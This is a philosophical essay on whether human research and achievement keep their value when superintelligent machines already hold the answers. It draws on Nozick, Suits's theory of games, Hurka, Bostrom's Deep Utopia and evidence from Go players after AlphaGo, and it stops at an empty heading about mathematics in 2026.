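False beliefs about a problem don't always matter this much. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard. He solved them thinking they were homework, and only later learned that they were famous unsolved problems. His mistake took nothing away from his work. The researcher's pride depends on the engineers, but nothing Dantzig valued depended on the problems being homework.

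Silent knowledge need not involve deception. A mathematician may wrongly assume that no machine has a proof of her theorem, but nobody has staged anything for her, and she can ask. The machine could truthfully tell her that it has a proof without showing it to her. It could also decline to say, but it would have to do so for every problem in the field, solved or not, because refusing only when it had an answer would reveal that it had one. A machine that said "no" while holding a proof would be deceiving her, like the institute.

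Selecting problems isn't dishonest either. Doctoral supervisors often choose a problem because they expect the student to be able to solve it, and the student usually knows this. The institute could choose problems for its researchers in the same way and tell them that the machine has the answers. Nozick's example gives no reason to object to protection that the researchers know about.

The researcher might agree in advance to be fooled, by signing a form asking the director to lie to her and then taking a drug to forget signing it. This would weaken any complaint she had against him, but the engineer still wouldn't exist. Nozick's reader also chooses the tank freely and then forgets, so Nozick's objection doesn't depend on force. He does allow short visits, which might teach people something or change them for the better. By that standard, two weeks of training with a staged emergency could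 be harmless, but a forty-year career built on invented emergencies would not be.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist would say the director has done the researcher a kindness. If she never finds out, her life feels exactly like the life of someone whose work helps real engineers, so it is just as good for her. If he had told her the truth, she would have known that nobody needed her work and would probably have enjoyed it less.

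The hedonist also has an explanation for why the institute seems so distasteful. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think moral concerns distort our comparisons between real and simulated lives. On their view, we prefer the real life because it does some good for other people, which is separate from how well it goes for the person living it. That may be true of many such comparisons, but it can't explain this one. Neither the researcher nor a colleague who openly proves known theorems again helps an engineer. If we would still rather be the colleague when both are equally happy, the benefit to others can't be the reason.

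However, it may be wrong to assume equal happiness. If proving theorems is dreary for someone who knows they have already been proved, the choice is between a pleasant deception and a duller reality. When Weijers asked people to make that kind of choice for the stranger, they split almost evenly. The researcher has lost something by being wrong about what her work has done, but forty happy years might make up for it. Nozick's example gives us a reason not to deceive her, but it doesn't prove that she is worse off overall.

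Hedonists have their own reason to be wary of the institute, because its secret has to last. If the chance of exposure were 1% each year, the secret would have about a one-in-three chance of coming out during a forty-year career. The researcher would then feel humiliated when she looked back on her prize and the engineer's letter, and everyone else who had worked there would feel humiliated too. Mathematicians elsewhere would wonder whether their own problems had already been solved. The colleague who had been openly proving known theorems would learn nothing new about that work.

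## Games and other difficulties chosen on purpose

A colleague who openly proves known theorems again is knowingly taking a longer route to something she could have at once. People do much the same when they play golf or solve crosswords. The philosopher Bernard Suits built a theory of games on this observation in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), a comic dialogue. Its hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and dies in the winter, and Suits takes his side against the ants. He argues that people who had everything else they could want would spend their time playing games, and he counts scientific research among the games.

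### Unnecessary obstacles

Suits sums up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts, which Thomas Hurka explains with golf in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. The prelusory goal is a result that someone could describe and achieve without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The lusory attitude is the player's willingness to accept these rules because they make the game possible.

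The attitude distinguishes players from people who are stuck with a slow method. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game. A player need not love the game. A professional golfer who cares only about money is still playing, because he accepts the rules in order to play golf. But Hurka's defence of games covers only people who play at least partly for the game's own sake, and who accept the rules because they make the task harder.

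By this definition, six years of work on a theorem may or may not be a game. If no machine has a proof, the mathematician is like the farmer, because the slow way is the only way. If a machine has a proof but she doesn't know about it, she still isn't playing a game. She is like a farmer who doesn't know that his neighbour has a harvester he could borrow. If she knows about the proof and leaves it unread so that she can do the work herself, her research becomes a game, even if nothing else about her working day changes. Her goal is to have a proof, her rule is not to look at the machine's, and she accepts that rule for the sake of the activity.

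### Striver and Seeker

In Suits's Utopia, computers that respond to people's thoughts supply everything anyone needs. Suits also removes psychological troubles, and he thinks art would die out because artists would have no misfortunes to draw on. For the first few years people travel and lie on beaches, and then they get bored.

One of them, John Striver, asks for work and takes up carpentry. He could have any house he liked by thinking of it, so he chooses to build one that is hard enough to be interesting but not so hard that he will botch it. Suits says this is no different from playing golf. Another, William Seeker, wants to discover truths. The computers have all of them on file, so he can seek them only by choosing not to look them up, which for Suits makes his science a game too.

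Seeker's position is more fragile than Striver's. Seeker's project could end if he overheard the answer, but Striver still has his own house to build even if there is a finished one next door. Striver also makes something the computers hadn't made, a particular house with his own joints in it, while Seeker adds only his own grasp of a truth the computers already had.

The book ends with a vision of how this society collapses. In the passage, which Mitchell quotes in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, the inhabitants come to feel that if their lives are merely games, those lives are "scarcely worth living". They start to believe that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. They persuade others and eventually pass laws against using the computers. After a while everyone believes that "the carpentry game and the science game" are vital work, and games go back to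 being pastimes. The book opens with a matching dream, in which everyone is already playing elaborate games while believing they are going about their ordinary business. Each person vanishes when they become convinced that they are playing a game.

According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), Deborah Vossen thinks Suits leaves his utopians a choice between delusion, in which they forget that they are playing, and oblivion, in which they lose their reason to exist. She looks for a way out in the experience athletes call being in the zone. Mitchell reads Suits's vision more as a comment on how thin and changeable the line between work and play is than as a forecast. He admits that after puzzling over the chapter a dozen times, he is still unsure what parts of it mean.

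The law against the computers is a kind of protected inquiry. In Suits's story people adopt it because they have fooled themselves, but they don't have to. Somebody can prefer a house that a friend built, or a poem that a person wrote, without being mistaken about either. The inhabitants go wrong only when they forget that they could have had the houses anyway. A society could pass the same law while remembering this, much as chess federations ban computers from tournaments without anyone believing that good chess moves are scarce. The law would then be a rule of the game, and nobody would be in the position of the researcher who received a letter from a fictitious engineer.

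The utopians Suits imagines feel that a life of games is hardly worth living. Suits doesn't argue that they are right, and his grasshopper thinks they are wrong.

### Why difficulty might be enough, and why it might not

Hurka rejects Suits's claim that playing games is the supreme good, but he thinks it is one good among others, partly because good games are difficult. Rock, paper, scissors is a poor game because it isn't. Like Bradford, he thinks achievements have to be difficult. He also takes Nozick's experience machine to show that people need a "rational connection to reality", which consists of knowledge on the theoretical side and achievement on the practical side.

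He illustrates the value of this connection with arithmetic. Suppose each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for each other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are then worth seven units. If the seven goals instead form a pyramid, with one at the top, two below it as means, and two more below each of those, the top goal is worth seven units, the middle two are worth three each and the bottom four are worth one each, for a total of 17. The numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they express the idea that achieving many goals within one complicated project is worth more than achieving the same number separately. The project is also harder, because it can go wrong in more places.

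The model can be used to estimate how much a machine's help might reduce the value of an achievement. Suppose a theorem rests on two lemmas, and each lemma rests on two smaller results. A mathematician who proves everything herself gets 17 units of value. If a machine gives her one lemma and the two results beneath it, she gets four units for the theorem, three for her own lemma and one for each of its two supporting results, or nine in total. She loses nearly half the value even though she did four of the seven steps. Hurka calculates the value of knowledge in the same way, but counts explanations instead of means. Someone who reads and understands the machine's whole proof could therefore have all 17 units of knowledge and none of achievement.

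His second reason is that if something is good, it is also good to love it for the quality that makes it good. A golfer who accepts the rules because they make golf hard is doing something difficult and loving its difficulty, and each adds value. The value of difficulty is easier to see in games than in other activities because the goals of games are trivial. When a farmer works by hand, the crop can distract us from whatever is good about the work itself, but nobody thinks golf is valuable because it gets balls into holes. Hurka contrasts this with Aristotle's view that when an activity aims at a product, the product must be better than the activity.

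Even so, Hurka ranks games below equally hard work with a good result. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends his life trying to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death because of what he did, his life was better in itself than if the city had been destroyed. On the same principle, we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Suits's utopians could go through all the procedures of a present-day doctor as a game, but they could also cure the patient by pushing a button. Hurka concludes that their world lacks the real good of producing good things that would not otherwise exist. He allows that it might still be the best world overall, just as a world without pain might be best although it has no room for compassion.

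This missing good is close to what Dietz calls contribution. On Hurka's ranking, a superintelligence would make research less valuable but not worthless, because the work would still be difficult even if nobody needed its results.

Tasioulas, in the other half of the pair, takes the opposite approach. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he thinks achievements in a game must get their value from something independently good about playing it, usually play itself. If he is right, a researcher who refuses the machine's answers out of grim duty may get very little from her struggle, because it isn't play. *Games and the Good Life* raises objections to both views and accepts neither as it stands. Still, a defence of rediscovery that relies on games seems to need people who enjoy rediscovering things.

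### Playing for the struggle

C. Thi Nguyen (2019) distinguishes achievement play, in which a person plays because she wants to win, from striving play, in which she temporarily takes on the wish to win so that she can enjoy the struggle. A striving player may sensibly refuse to read a strategy guide that would help her beat her husband every evening, since the games would become dull. But she still has to try her best when they play, because she won't get the absorption she wants if she keeps reminding herself that winning doesn't matter.

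Nguyen holds that much of the value of striving play lies in aesthetic experiences, such as the pleasure of finding a move that fits the position exactly. Hurka (2022) agrees that these experiences have worth but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. Nguyen objects to the achievement view on the grounds that difficulty is a "commonplace", an objection Hurka finds puzzling. Presumably Nguyen means that life is already full of difficulties and few of them are worth having. If so, the objection would not apply in Suits's Utopia, where difficulty is one of the few things people have to make for themselves.

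Striving play is encouraging for anyone who loves the feeling of working on a problem, because a machine that has the answer doesn't change that feeling unless she thinks about it. But it suits fewer mathematicians than one might expect. A striving player wants to win only until the game ends, while a mathematician who has failed to prove a theorem after six years still wants to prove it. To become a striving player, she would have to want something different, and a rule against looking at the answer can't change what she wants. Her new goal would be what Nick Bostrom calls an artificial purpose, which the next section discusses.

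John Danaher, who wrote about achievement gaps with Sven Nyholm, defends a life of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He compares a future in which people merge with machines to remain useful with one in which they give up being useful and devote themselves to games and similar pursuits, in whatever communities they like. He prefers the second, because games still offer skill, effort and company, and because trying to keep up with the machines prolongs much of what is bad about work. This is a good answer to the fear that people would have nothing left to achieve, but it doesn't remove the loss Hurka describes, because playing games doesn't feed or cure anyone.

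People already pay a great deal for unnecessary obstacles. Hurka (2019) points out in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* that they spent more than $109 billion on video games in 2017. But most of them had jobs or studies to go back to, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would feel if games were their whole life.

The games Suits's utopians would play are less obvious than the examples of Striver and Seeker suggest. In *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, Yorke (2018) distinguishes games-by-default, in which people keep doing today's jobs after the work is no longer needed, from games-by-design, which are invented to draw out human capacities. He thinks Suits meant mainly the second kind. To explain why, he imagines a person as a panel of a hundred switches, one for each capacity. Some switches stay off unless the person plays the right game, and a life goes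 better the more of them are on. He suggests a sport in which players control their moves by flexing their back muscles, which hardly anyone has had a reason to do skilfully.

Yorke considers the objection that we know too little about human capacities, or about designing games, to do this well. Jon Pike pointed out that no rulebook could create a sport of unaided human flight, because people would need wings. Yorke replies that games only have to bring out capacities people already have. In earlier work he posed a dilemma for Suits. If utopian games resemble ours, they will not keep people interested for ever, and if they are completely different, we can't tell whether to want such a life. The first half of the dilemma is troubling mainly for people who never die, since plenty of people play chess or golf for sixty years without tiring of it.

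Designed games could weaken the case for protected inquiry. Hirji's theory supports that case because a gifted mathematician may have no way other than research to reach the limit of her ability. If a game tested the same ability as fully as research does, nobody would need to reserve any theorems for humans. Such a game may be possible, but existing games are a poor substitute. Their rules define what counts as winning, whereas a research mathematician spends much of her time working out which questions are worth asking and inventing the concepts needed to ask them.

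### A puzzle with a solution page

Whether Seeker is still inquiring depends on what he wants to find out. A detective who refuses to watch the security camera footage is not really trying to learn who stole the necklace, however carefully she dusts for fingerprints. Similarly, someone who leaves a reliable machine's proof unread can't mainly want to know whether the theorem is true.

He may want to know why it is true, and he may understand the proof better if he struggles with the problem first. In that case he is studying rather than playing a game as Suits defines it, because his slow method is no less efficient for his purpose. One way to tell the difference is that a student looks at the answer when further struggle would teach her nothing. A player still doesn't look, just as a marathon runner doesn't take a taxi once the race has stopped making her fitter.

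Once a machine has the answers on file, the problem changes even for people who never look at them. A puzzle setter makes sure that a puzzle has a solution of about the right length. Nobody does this for a researcher, who may spend ten years trying to prove a statement that is false, and part of her skill is knowing when to give up. Seeker knows that the machine has an answer, so he knows there is one to find. This removes some of the risk of research, which some people would welcome.

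The change in Seeker's relations with other researchers is probably more serious. A mathematician has a reason to prove a useful lemma well and explain it clearly because her colleagues can build on it. If they can all consult the file, they don't need her lemma, and her work becomes a private pursuit. But if they all agree not to consult it, they need one another's results again. Her lemma is then useful to them even though the machine could have supplied it, just as a good pass is useful to a football team even though the match itself serves no purpose. A community that keeps this rule is doing something much closer to inquiry than Seeker is alone.

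Cheating could also do more harm in mathematics than in games. Many mathematicians would object to comparing the two, because they deny that mathematics is a game, and some have said so in response to the events of 2026. For those who accept the comparison, chess and Go offer years of experience with answers that anyone can look up.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a free program on a phone plays better than any human. People still play chess. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Those are registered accounts, and many of their owners probably played only once or twice. Much of the growth also came from the pandemic and a popular television series, so the figures don't show that machines made chess more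 attractive. But they are strong evidence against the prediction that people lose interest in a difficult activity once a machine does it better.

Chess players have had to agree not to use computers during a game and to police that agreement, and they now accuse one another of breaking it. Kasparov had the opposite suspicion about Deep Blue, that a human had helped the machine. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he found its play so creative that he accused IBM of cheating, and he kept up the accusation for nearly twenty years.

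AlphaGo led some of the best Go players to question human knowledge and creativity, a loss that had little to do with their results. Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that people had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, only for computers to show that humans were "completely wrong", and that perhaps nobody had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". Months later, that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Lee Sedol, whose complaint was about rank, also said that AlphaGo's moves had made him question human creativity. Ke Jie seems to have believed that his profession was making discoveries about Go, and he lost confidence in those discoveries.

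Players responded by studying the machines, and their play improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. To score a move, the researchers had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own best move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. If KataGo estimated a 55% chance after its own move and 52% after the human's, the human move scored 97 out of 100. They measured a game's novelty by how early it reached a sequence of moves that nobody in the records had played before.

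The quality of play in Go had changed little for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017, and players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before these programs, a novel move scored on average about 0.61 points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. These differences are small for a single move, but they add up over the thirty moves per player that Shin and colleagues studied in each game.

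Shin and colleagues conclude that the players' memorizing the machine's moves can't be the whole explanation. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, though memory should be of little use there because 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. They also added 600,000 machine moves to the records as if somebody had played them before AlphaGo, so that copied moves would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. They leave open whether trying new moves made the players better or whether both changes had some other cause.

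Using KataGo to judge play raises a further doubt. Many professionals now train with programs like it, so part of the rise may mean that they have learned to play the moves it rates highly. This is a modest worry, since those moves win games. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence that the machines caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The paper also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

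AI has had less influence on how games begin. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on which openings people chose. The variety of openings has fallen recently, but he links this to a change in who plays whom, as many small groups of players have merged into a few large ones. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because players can begin a game conventionally and still do something new at the eighth move.

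Go players could learn so much from the machine without spoiling their game because an opponent will soon lead them into a position that no record covers, and the rules require them to work out their own moves from there. A mathematician who learns as much from machine proofs still has to find an open problem, or agree with others to treat a solved one as open.

She might also find unaided work less appealing after working with AI. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues tested something like this in four experiments with 3,500 participants, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Participants did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. According to *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025), people who went from working with ChatGPT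 to working alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom. The researchers think participants felt less connected to a task when they weren't fully in charge of the result.

Writing a performance review is very different from proving a theorem. These participants had not chosen their tasks out of love, and the experiments measured how they felt soon afterwards, so the results are weak evidence about a mathematician who works on a problem for six years. They do suggest a problem for anyone who plans to use the machine for some questions and save others for herself, because people became bored when they went back to working alone. The remedies that Wu and colleagues suggest to employers include rotating between assisted and independent tasks. Braun mentions no test of this, and it would make people go through the same unwelcome change repeatedly.

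## Purpose when nothing needs to be done

An office worker who finds unaided work dull after using ChatGPT still has a reason to do it, because her employer wants the report. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) asks what people would live for if nobody needed anything from them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of superintelligence, assumes here that it has gone well. People live in a solved world, where technology can meet every practical need without human effort, and they can alter their bodies and minds as they please. The book is written as a week of lectures with students interrupting, and Bostrom considers many answers without settling on one.

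### Shallow and deep redundancy

Most arguments about automation are about jobs. If machines did all the paid work, people would face what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem. His solution is a leisure culture that raises people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation. A mathematician whose department closed could keep proving theorems at home, as some retired mathematicians already do.

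Deep redundancy means that human effort is unnecessary even for private ends. Leisure doesn't solve this, because much of it is also a means to an end. A woman who jogs and takes a class in Italian wants to be healthy and to speak Italian. In Bostrom's examples, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and a machine could edit her brain so that she knew Italian without studying. She could still jog, but her health would no longer be a reason to. A mathematician working at home has the same problem if she works to get proofs, learn something or keep her mind sharp, because a machine could provide all of these.

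Raising children is a harder case. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes Bostrom's artificial nanny, which would be better for a child than any parent and would even have the right flaws. A parent who insisted on "D.I.Y. parenting" would then always do the child some harm. Bostrom sounded less bleak in a later interview, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025). When Bi suggested that few parents would hand over the whole role, Bostrom agreed that continuing a relationship between two particular people has some value, even if a robot could do everything better. This reason applies more strongly to the father of an eight-year-old than to the father of a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue yet.

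Deep redundancy threatens an activity to the extent that people value it for results they could get another way. It threatens parenthood less than it threatens jogging, and research seems more like jogging.

It would probably not reach every part of intellectual life at once, though. Bostrom told Bi that to install Italian in someone's brain, a machine would have to read the state of billions or trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that added the language without damaging the person's memories or personality, and physically make them. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until one exists people will have to learn by reading, thinking and talking. The investor Steve Jurvetson, reviewing the book on steve.blog (2024), expects changes to human biology to be far slower than progress in AI. If he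 is right, there could be a long period when machines make all the discoveries but people still have to study to understand them. A superintelligence might also speed up the biology, so it is hard to predict how long this period would last.

### Five layers of reply

Bostrom's reply starts with an empty life and adds good things one layer at a time. He describes most of these layers in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024). The first layer is pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but possibly the most important single thing. Inquiry has no role in this layer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a utopian walking through the woods at sunrise and feeling the excitement Einstein felt at his first glimpse of relativity. She wouldn't need to have discovered anything or even know any physics.

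The second layer is the texture of experience, or what the pleasure is about. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, admiring goodness or understanding truths. The Independent gives the example of studying quantum physics with enhanced minds. This layer has plenty of room for science, but only for learning what has already been discovered. It would suit someone who wants to understand Euclid's proof but not someone who wants to have discovered it.

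People also do some things for their own sake, such as singing in the bath. A person can play with numbers in the same spirit, without caring much what she finds. But most research aims at a particular result. A mathematician wants to prove a certain theorem, and the machine can prove it for her.

Bostrom's fourth layer, artificial purpose, is meant to address that difficulty by applying Suits's theory of games. An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts to have something worth striving for. Bostrom points out that the goal has to include limits on the means, as it does in golf, so the mathematician's goal would be to prove her theorem without the machine's help.

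Astral Codex Ten suggests that accurate forecasts could undermine this layer even if nobody takes shortcuts. Suppose scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift in two years. Alexander doubts that weightlifting would still be much of a sport. A superintelligence might similarly know that a certain mathematician will prove her theorem next March, or that she never will. She could refuse to hear the forecast, just as she refuses to read the proof. But having to keep avoiding such information would make it hard to forget that she had invented the purpose herself.

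The fifth layer is social and cultural ties, which Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement. He hopes it can provide purposes that people have not simply made up, because they come from other people's wishes and from shared traditions. If inquiry can keep a purpose that doesn't feel made up, as the goal of golf does, that purpose will have to come from this layer.

### Whether the interesting discoveries run out

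Bostrom treats interestingness as a value in its own right, and suggests that people care about it because exploring taught their ancestors useful things. Steve.blog quotes his prediction that, at the scale of the cosmos, objective interestingness will peak at about the time superintelligence arrives. He thinks it may stay very high for a decade or so and then fall far below the level of even the most stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries may already have been made.

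Jurvetson thinks this is plainly false. He argues that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so the supply grows exponentially. He adds that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run something just as complex. He is right about the growth if any number of ideas can go into a combination. A hundred ideas make only 4,950 pairs, but they make more than 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. However, most of those combinations would be about as interesting as the product of two random forty-digit numbers. Darwin's theory explained the variety of living things all at once, and there may not be many more ideas that important to find.

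Even an endless supply of good questions wouldn't solve the problem of human purpose. In another passage that Jurvetson quotes, this time with approval, Bostrom allows that science and art might never run out of material if they described the world's changing patterns instead of its timeless laws, but he says other minds would discover those patterns far more efficiently than people could.

Within a single life, a discovery can be interesting even if others have already made it. Bostrom tells his students that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to them as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. In percentage terms, a baby learns faster than any student. Yet few people think life gets steadily worse from the age of one, and Bostrom suggests that adults' more sophisticated understanding makes up for their slower learning. The baby's discoveries were also new only to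 the baby. If a life were interesting only when it contained discoveries new to the cosmos, nearly every life so far would have been dull, including the lives of most scientists. Someone who studies number theory for sixty years will not learn everything people already know about it, let alone what a machine could add.

Very long lives might be different. Bostrom expects each extra year to become less interesting quite quickly, but he offers some consolations. A life that had stopped developing could still be like a kaleidoscope, with the same rules making endless new patterns. And a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. That is probably true of tea, but she has nothing left to find out from a theorem she has understood for a hundred years.

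More usefully, he suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might not want all the answers immediately. They could spread the mysteries out and save some for special occasions, like bottles of a rare champagne. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he said. This gives somebody a reason to ration what she reads without restricting what other people may know, provided they don't tell her the answers. Since his late teens, however, Bostrom has thought of philosophy as having a deadline, and in his own career he has preferred questions whose answers would be useful now to those that could wait a few hundred years for better minds.

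### Things nobody else can do for you

In the rest of his conversation with Clearer Thinking, republished in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom explains how some purposes could survive deep redundancy. Suppose Anna wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Anna to do something herself. Anna then can't get what she wants by sending a machine to do it. Bostrom admits that the example is a little hokey in this bare form, and Alexander says that one version, in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, is gimmicky.

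Bostrom thinks there are many reasons for doing things ourselves, which he calls quiet values. We overlook them at present because more urgent needs take our attention. For example, a man who has promised to visit a friend in hospital doesn't keep his promise by sending someone who is better company. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on its owner's behalf, and a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have continued its tradition. Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer, adds that a couple may feel let down if the best man gets his wedding speech from an AI, even if the speech is very good.

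Some scientific purposes, like that of a wedding speech, seem to require people to do the work themselves. For example, mathematicians sometimes mark a colleague's sixtieth birthday with a volume of papers. A contributor has a reason to prove his own theorem rather than take one from a machine, because the purpose is to give a friend something he made. But he could achieve most of that purpose with another handmade gift, such as a scarf.

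A promise works in much the same way. Suppose a dying professor asks her former student to finish the proof she has worked on for thirty years. If she wants the student to be the one who finishes it, only he can do what she asks. If she wants to know how the proof goes, he should ask the machine at once. I suspect most professors in her position would want to see the proof.

Tradition seems more promising, since people have been doing mathematics for thousands of years and machines cannot continue that on their behalf. But fasting, for example, has no product that a machine could deliver sooner, whereas mathematicians have always wanted theorems and have generally welcomed quicker ways of getting them. Refusing the quickest way would therefore change the tradition considerably, though it need not make it worthless. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild a wooden shrine every twenty years next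 to the old one, partly to pass on their skills, and nobody thinks the work is wasted just because the old shrine is still standing. Mathematicians could similarly keep their skills alive by proving known theorems again. That would preserve the craft, but many of them took up mathematics to find things out.

Understanding is the clearest example of a scientific purpose that requires a person's own effort. Nobody can understand a theorem for someone else, just as nobody can fast for someone else, so until machines can edit brains, anyone who wants to understand a theorem will have to study it. But the theorem can already have been proved, as it was for the pupil with Euclid's proof. Purposes that do need an open question, such as curing a disease or settling a conjecture, don't ordinarily require any particular person's effort, or even a human being's.

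The exception would be a question that people wanted a human to answer. Alexander suggests that a player in a sports competition has a fairly natural purpose if her community cares about the result, as people care about the World Cup. If enough people sincerely wanted to see a human prove the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematicians working on it would have a purpose that no machine could fulfil for them. That purpose would depend entirely on public interest, however, and mathematics has never attracted as much of it as football has.

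### Open-ended work and worthwhile objects

The philosopher Neil Levy would probably think that purposes like these miss the best kind of meaning. In *Downshifting and meaning in life* (2005), he considers people who work less to have more time for friends, family and personal development. He agrees that these things make life meaningful, but he thinks people can find "superlative" meaning only in work on open-ended projects that aim at goods beyond ourselves. People refine the goals of these projects as they pursue them. Justice and knowledge are examples. Nobody ever completes the pursuit of either, but it isn't futile, because the goal grows as people make progress.

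On Levy's view, a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would complete one task without completing the project of understanding numbers. The proof might even suggest questions nobody had thought to ask. But a superintelligence could ask and answer those questions too, and then human work on them would no longer contribute much to anything of value beyond the people doing it. Levy's theory therefore supports step 2 as well as step 1. It ranks inquiry above cabinet-making, which Bradford's does not, and it implies that people would lose the most meaningful kind of work if machines took over inquiry.

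It is less clear why this kind of meaning should be confined to work. A mother who tries to give her son a good life has to discover what a good life for him would be, and her idea of it changes as he grows up. She also aims at his good rather than her own. Raising a child therefore seems to meet Levy's conditions, and Bostrom thinks relationships are among the purposes most likely to survive. In *Meaningful Rest*, Scripter complains that recent theories of meaning in life have encouraged an obsession with being busy and achieving things, and his main example is Levy's criticism of downshifters.

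The American philosopher Susan Wolf requires less of a meaningful life than Levy does. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she holds that a life has meaning when a person loves something worth loving and engages with it in some positive way. In her view, fulfilment alone is not enough. She imagines a man who lives to copy *War and Peace* by hand, and she doesn't think his enthusiasm makes his life meaningful.

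Proving a known theorem again resembles copying out *War and Peace* in that the world gets a second copy of something it already had. But someone could copy the novel without understanding a sentence of it, while a mathematician can't find a proof without understanding. She is more like an amateur cellist playing Bach's suites. Better players recorded them long ago and the cellist adds nothing to them, but she is still engaging with something of great worth. Wolf's condition seems to allow rediscovery as long as the theorem is worth understanding. It would exclude many other artificial purposes, such as finding the prime factors of every number plate in the street.

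Some of the commentators in Wolf's book, including the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, question whether meaning needs objective worth. The poet and philosopher John Koethe raises the difficulty that nobody can be sure whether avant-garde art is worthwhile, because people disagree about what would count as success. Researchers often have the same uncertainty about a new line of work, sometimes for decades. A superintelligence could tell them at the start whether it would lead to anything. That would have saved William Shanks years of calculation, but some researchers would miss the uncertainty.

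### Weighing the loss

Bostrom's most direct opponent is the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. As Hammerton explains, Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom concedes that lives in a deeply redundant world would fail this test. But people there could still love and appreciate what is good, probably better than we can, and he asks why that should not be enough.

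Hammerton finds the question fair but wants an answer to it. Bostrom shows that life in utopia is meaningful according to one plausible theory, his own, without showing that his theory is better than Metz's. He also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lack of meaning, but he doesn't say how much pleasure is worth how much meaning. Without a way to weigh them, nobody can tell whether people would be better off. The objection is a good one, and it applies equally to anyone who thinks people are entitled to protected inquiry because nothing could compensate them for losing it.

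Hammerton adds that many readers may not see why deep redundancy deserves five hundred pages when it depends on such distant technology. This objection seems right about getting fit while asleep, but it is less convincing about discovery, which machines could take over long before anyone can edit a brain.

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, has a different complaint. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, he says that Bostrom asks what people very like Bostrom would want. Others, past and present, have cared more about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, and future people will have values that we can't foresee. Another blogger, Bayesian Investor, thinks in the review *Deep Utopia* (2024) that Bostrom should have said much more about the Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. If they are right, people who grow up with superintelligence may not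 miss being the ones who find things out, though that is little comfort to somebody who is halfway through a career when it arrives.

Perhaps most people never got much out of doing work that needed to be done. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that most people already live without the most demanding purposes, such as making a unique and interesting contribution to many other people's lives. "We're just sort of getting by," he writes. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a life without such a contribution is meaningless, because it would follow that most lives have always been meaningless. It is weaker against the more modest claim that people like to be needed. A bus driver may hate the early shifts and still be proud that her wages feed her children. In a solved world she would no longer have to work the shifts, but her children would not depend on her for food.

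The bus driver would not lose any opportunity to do research, because she never had one. Only about one person in a thousand works as a researcher today. In a solved world she would have free time, a patient teacher and as many problems as she liked at the right level of difficulty, and she might take up mathematics for the first time. Far more people could then enjoy inquiry as an artificial purpose than have ever done it as a job. The few people who already do research because somebody needs the answer would have the most to lose.

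## What happened in mathematics in 2026

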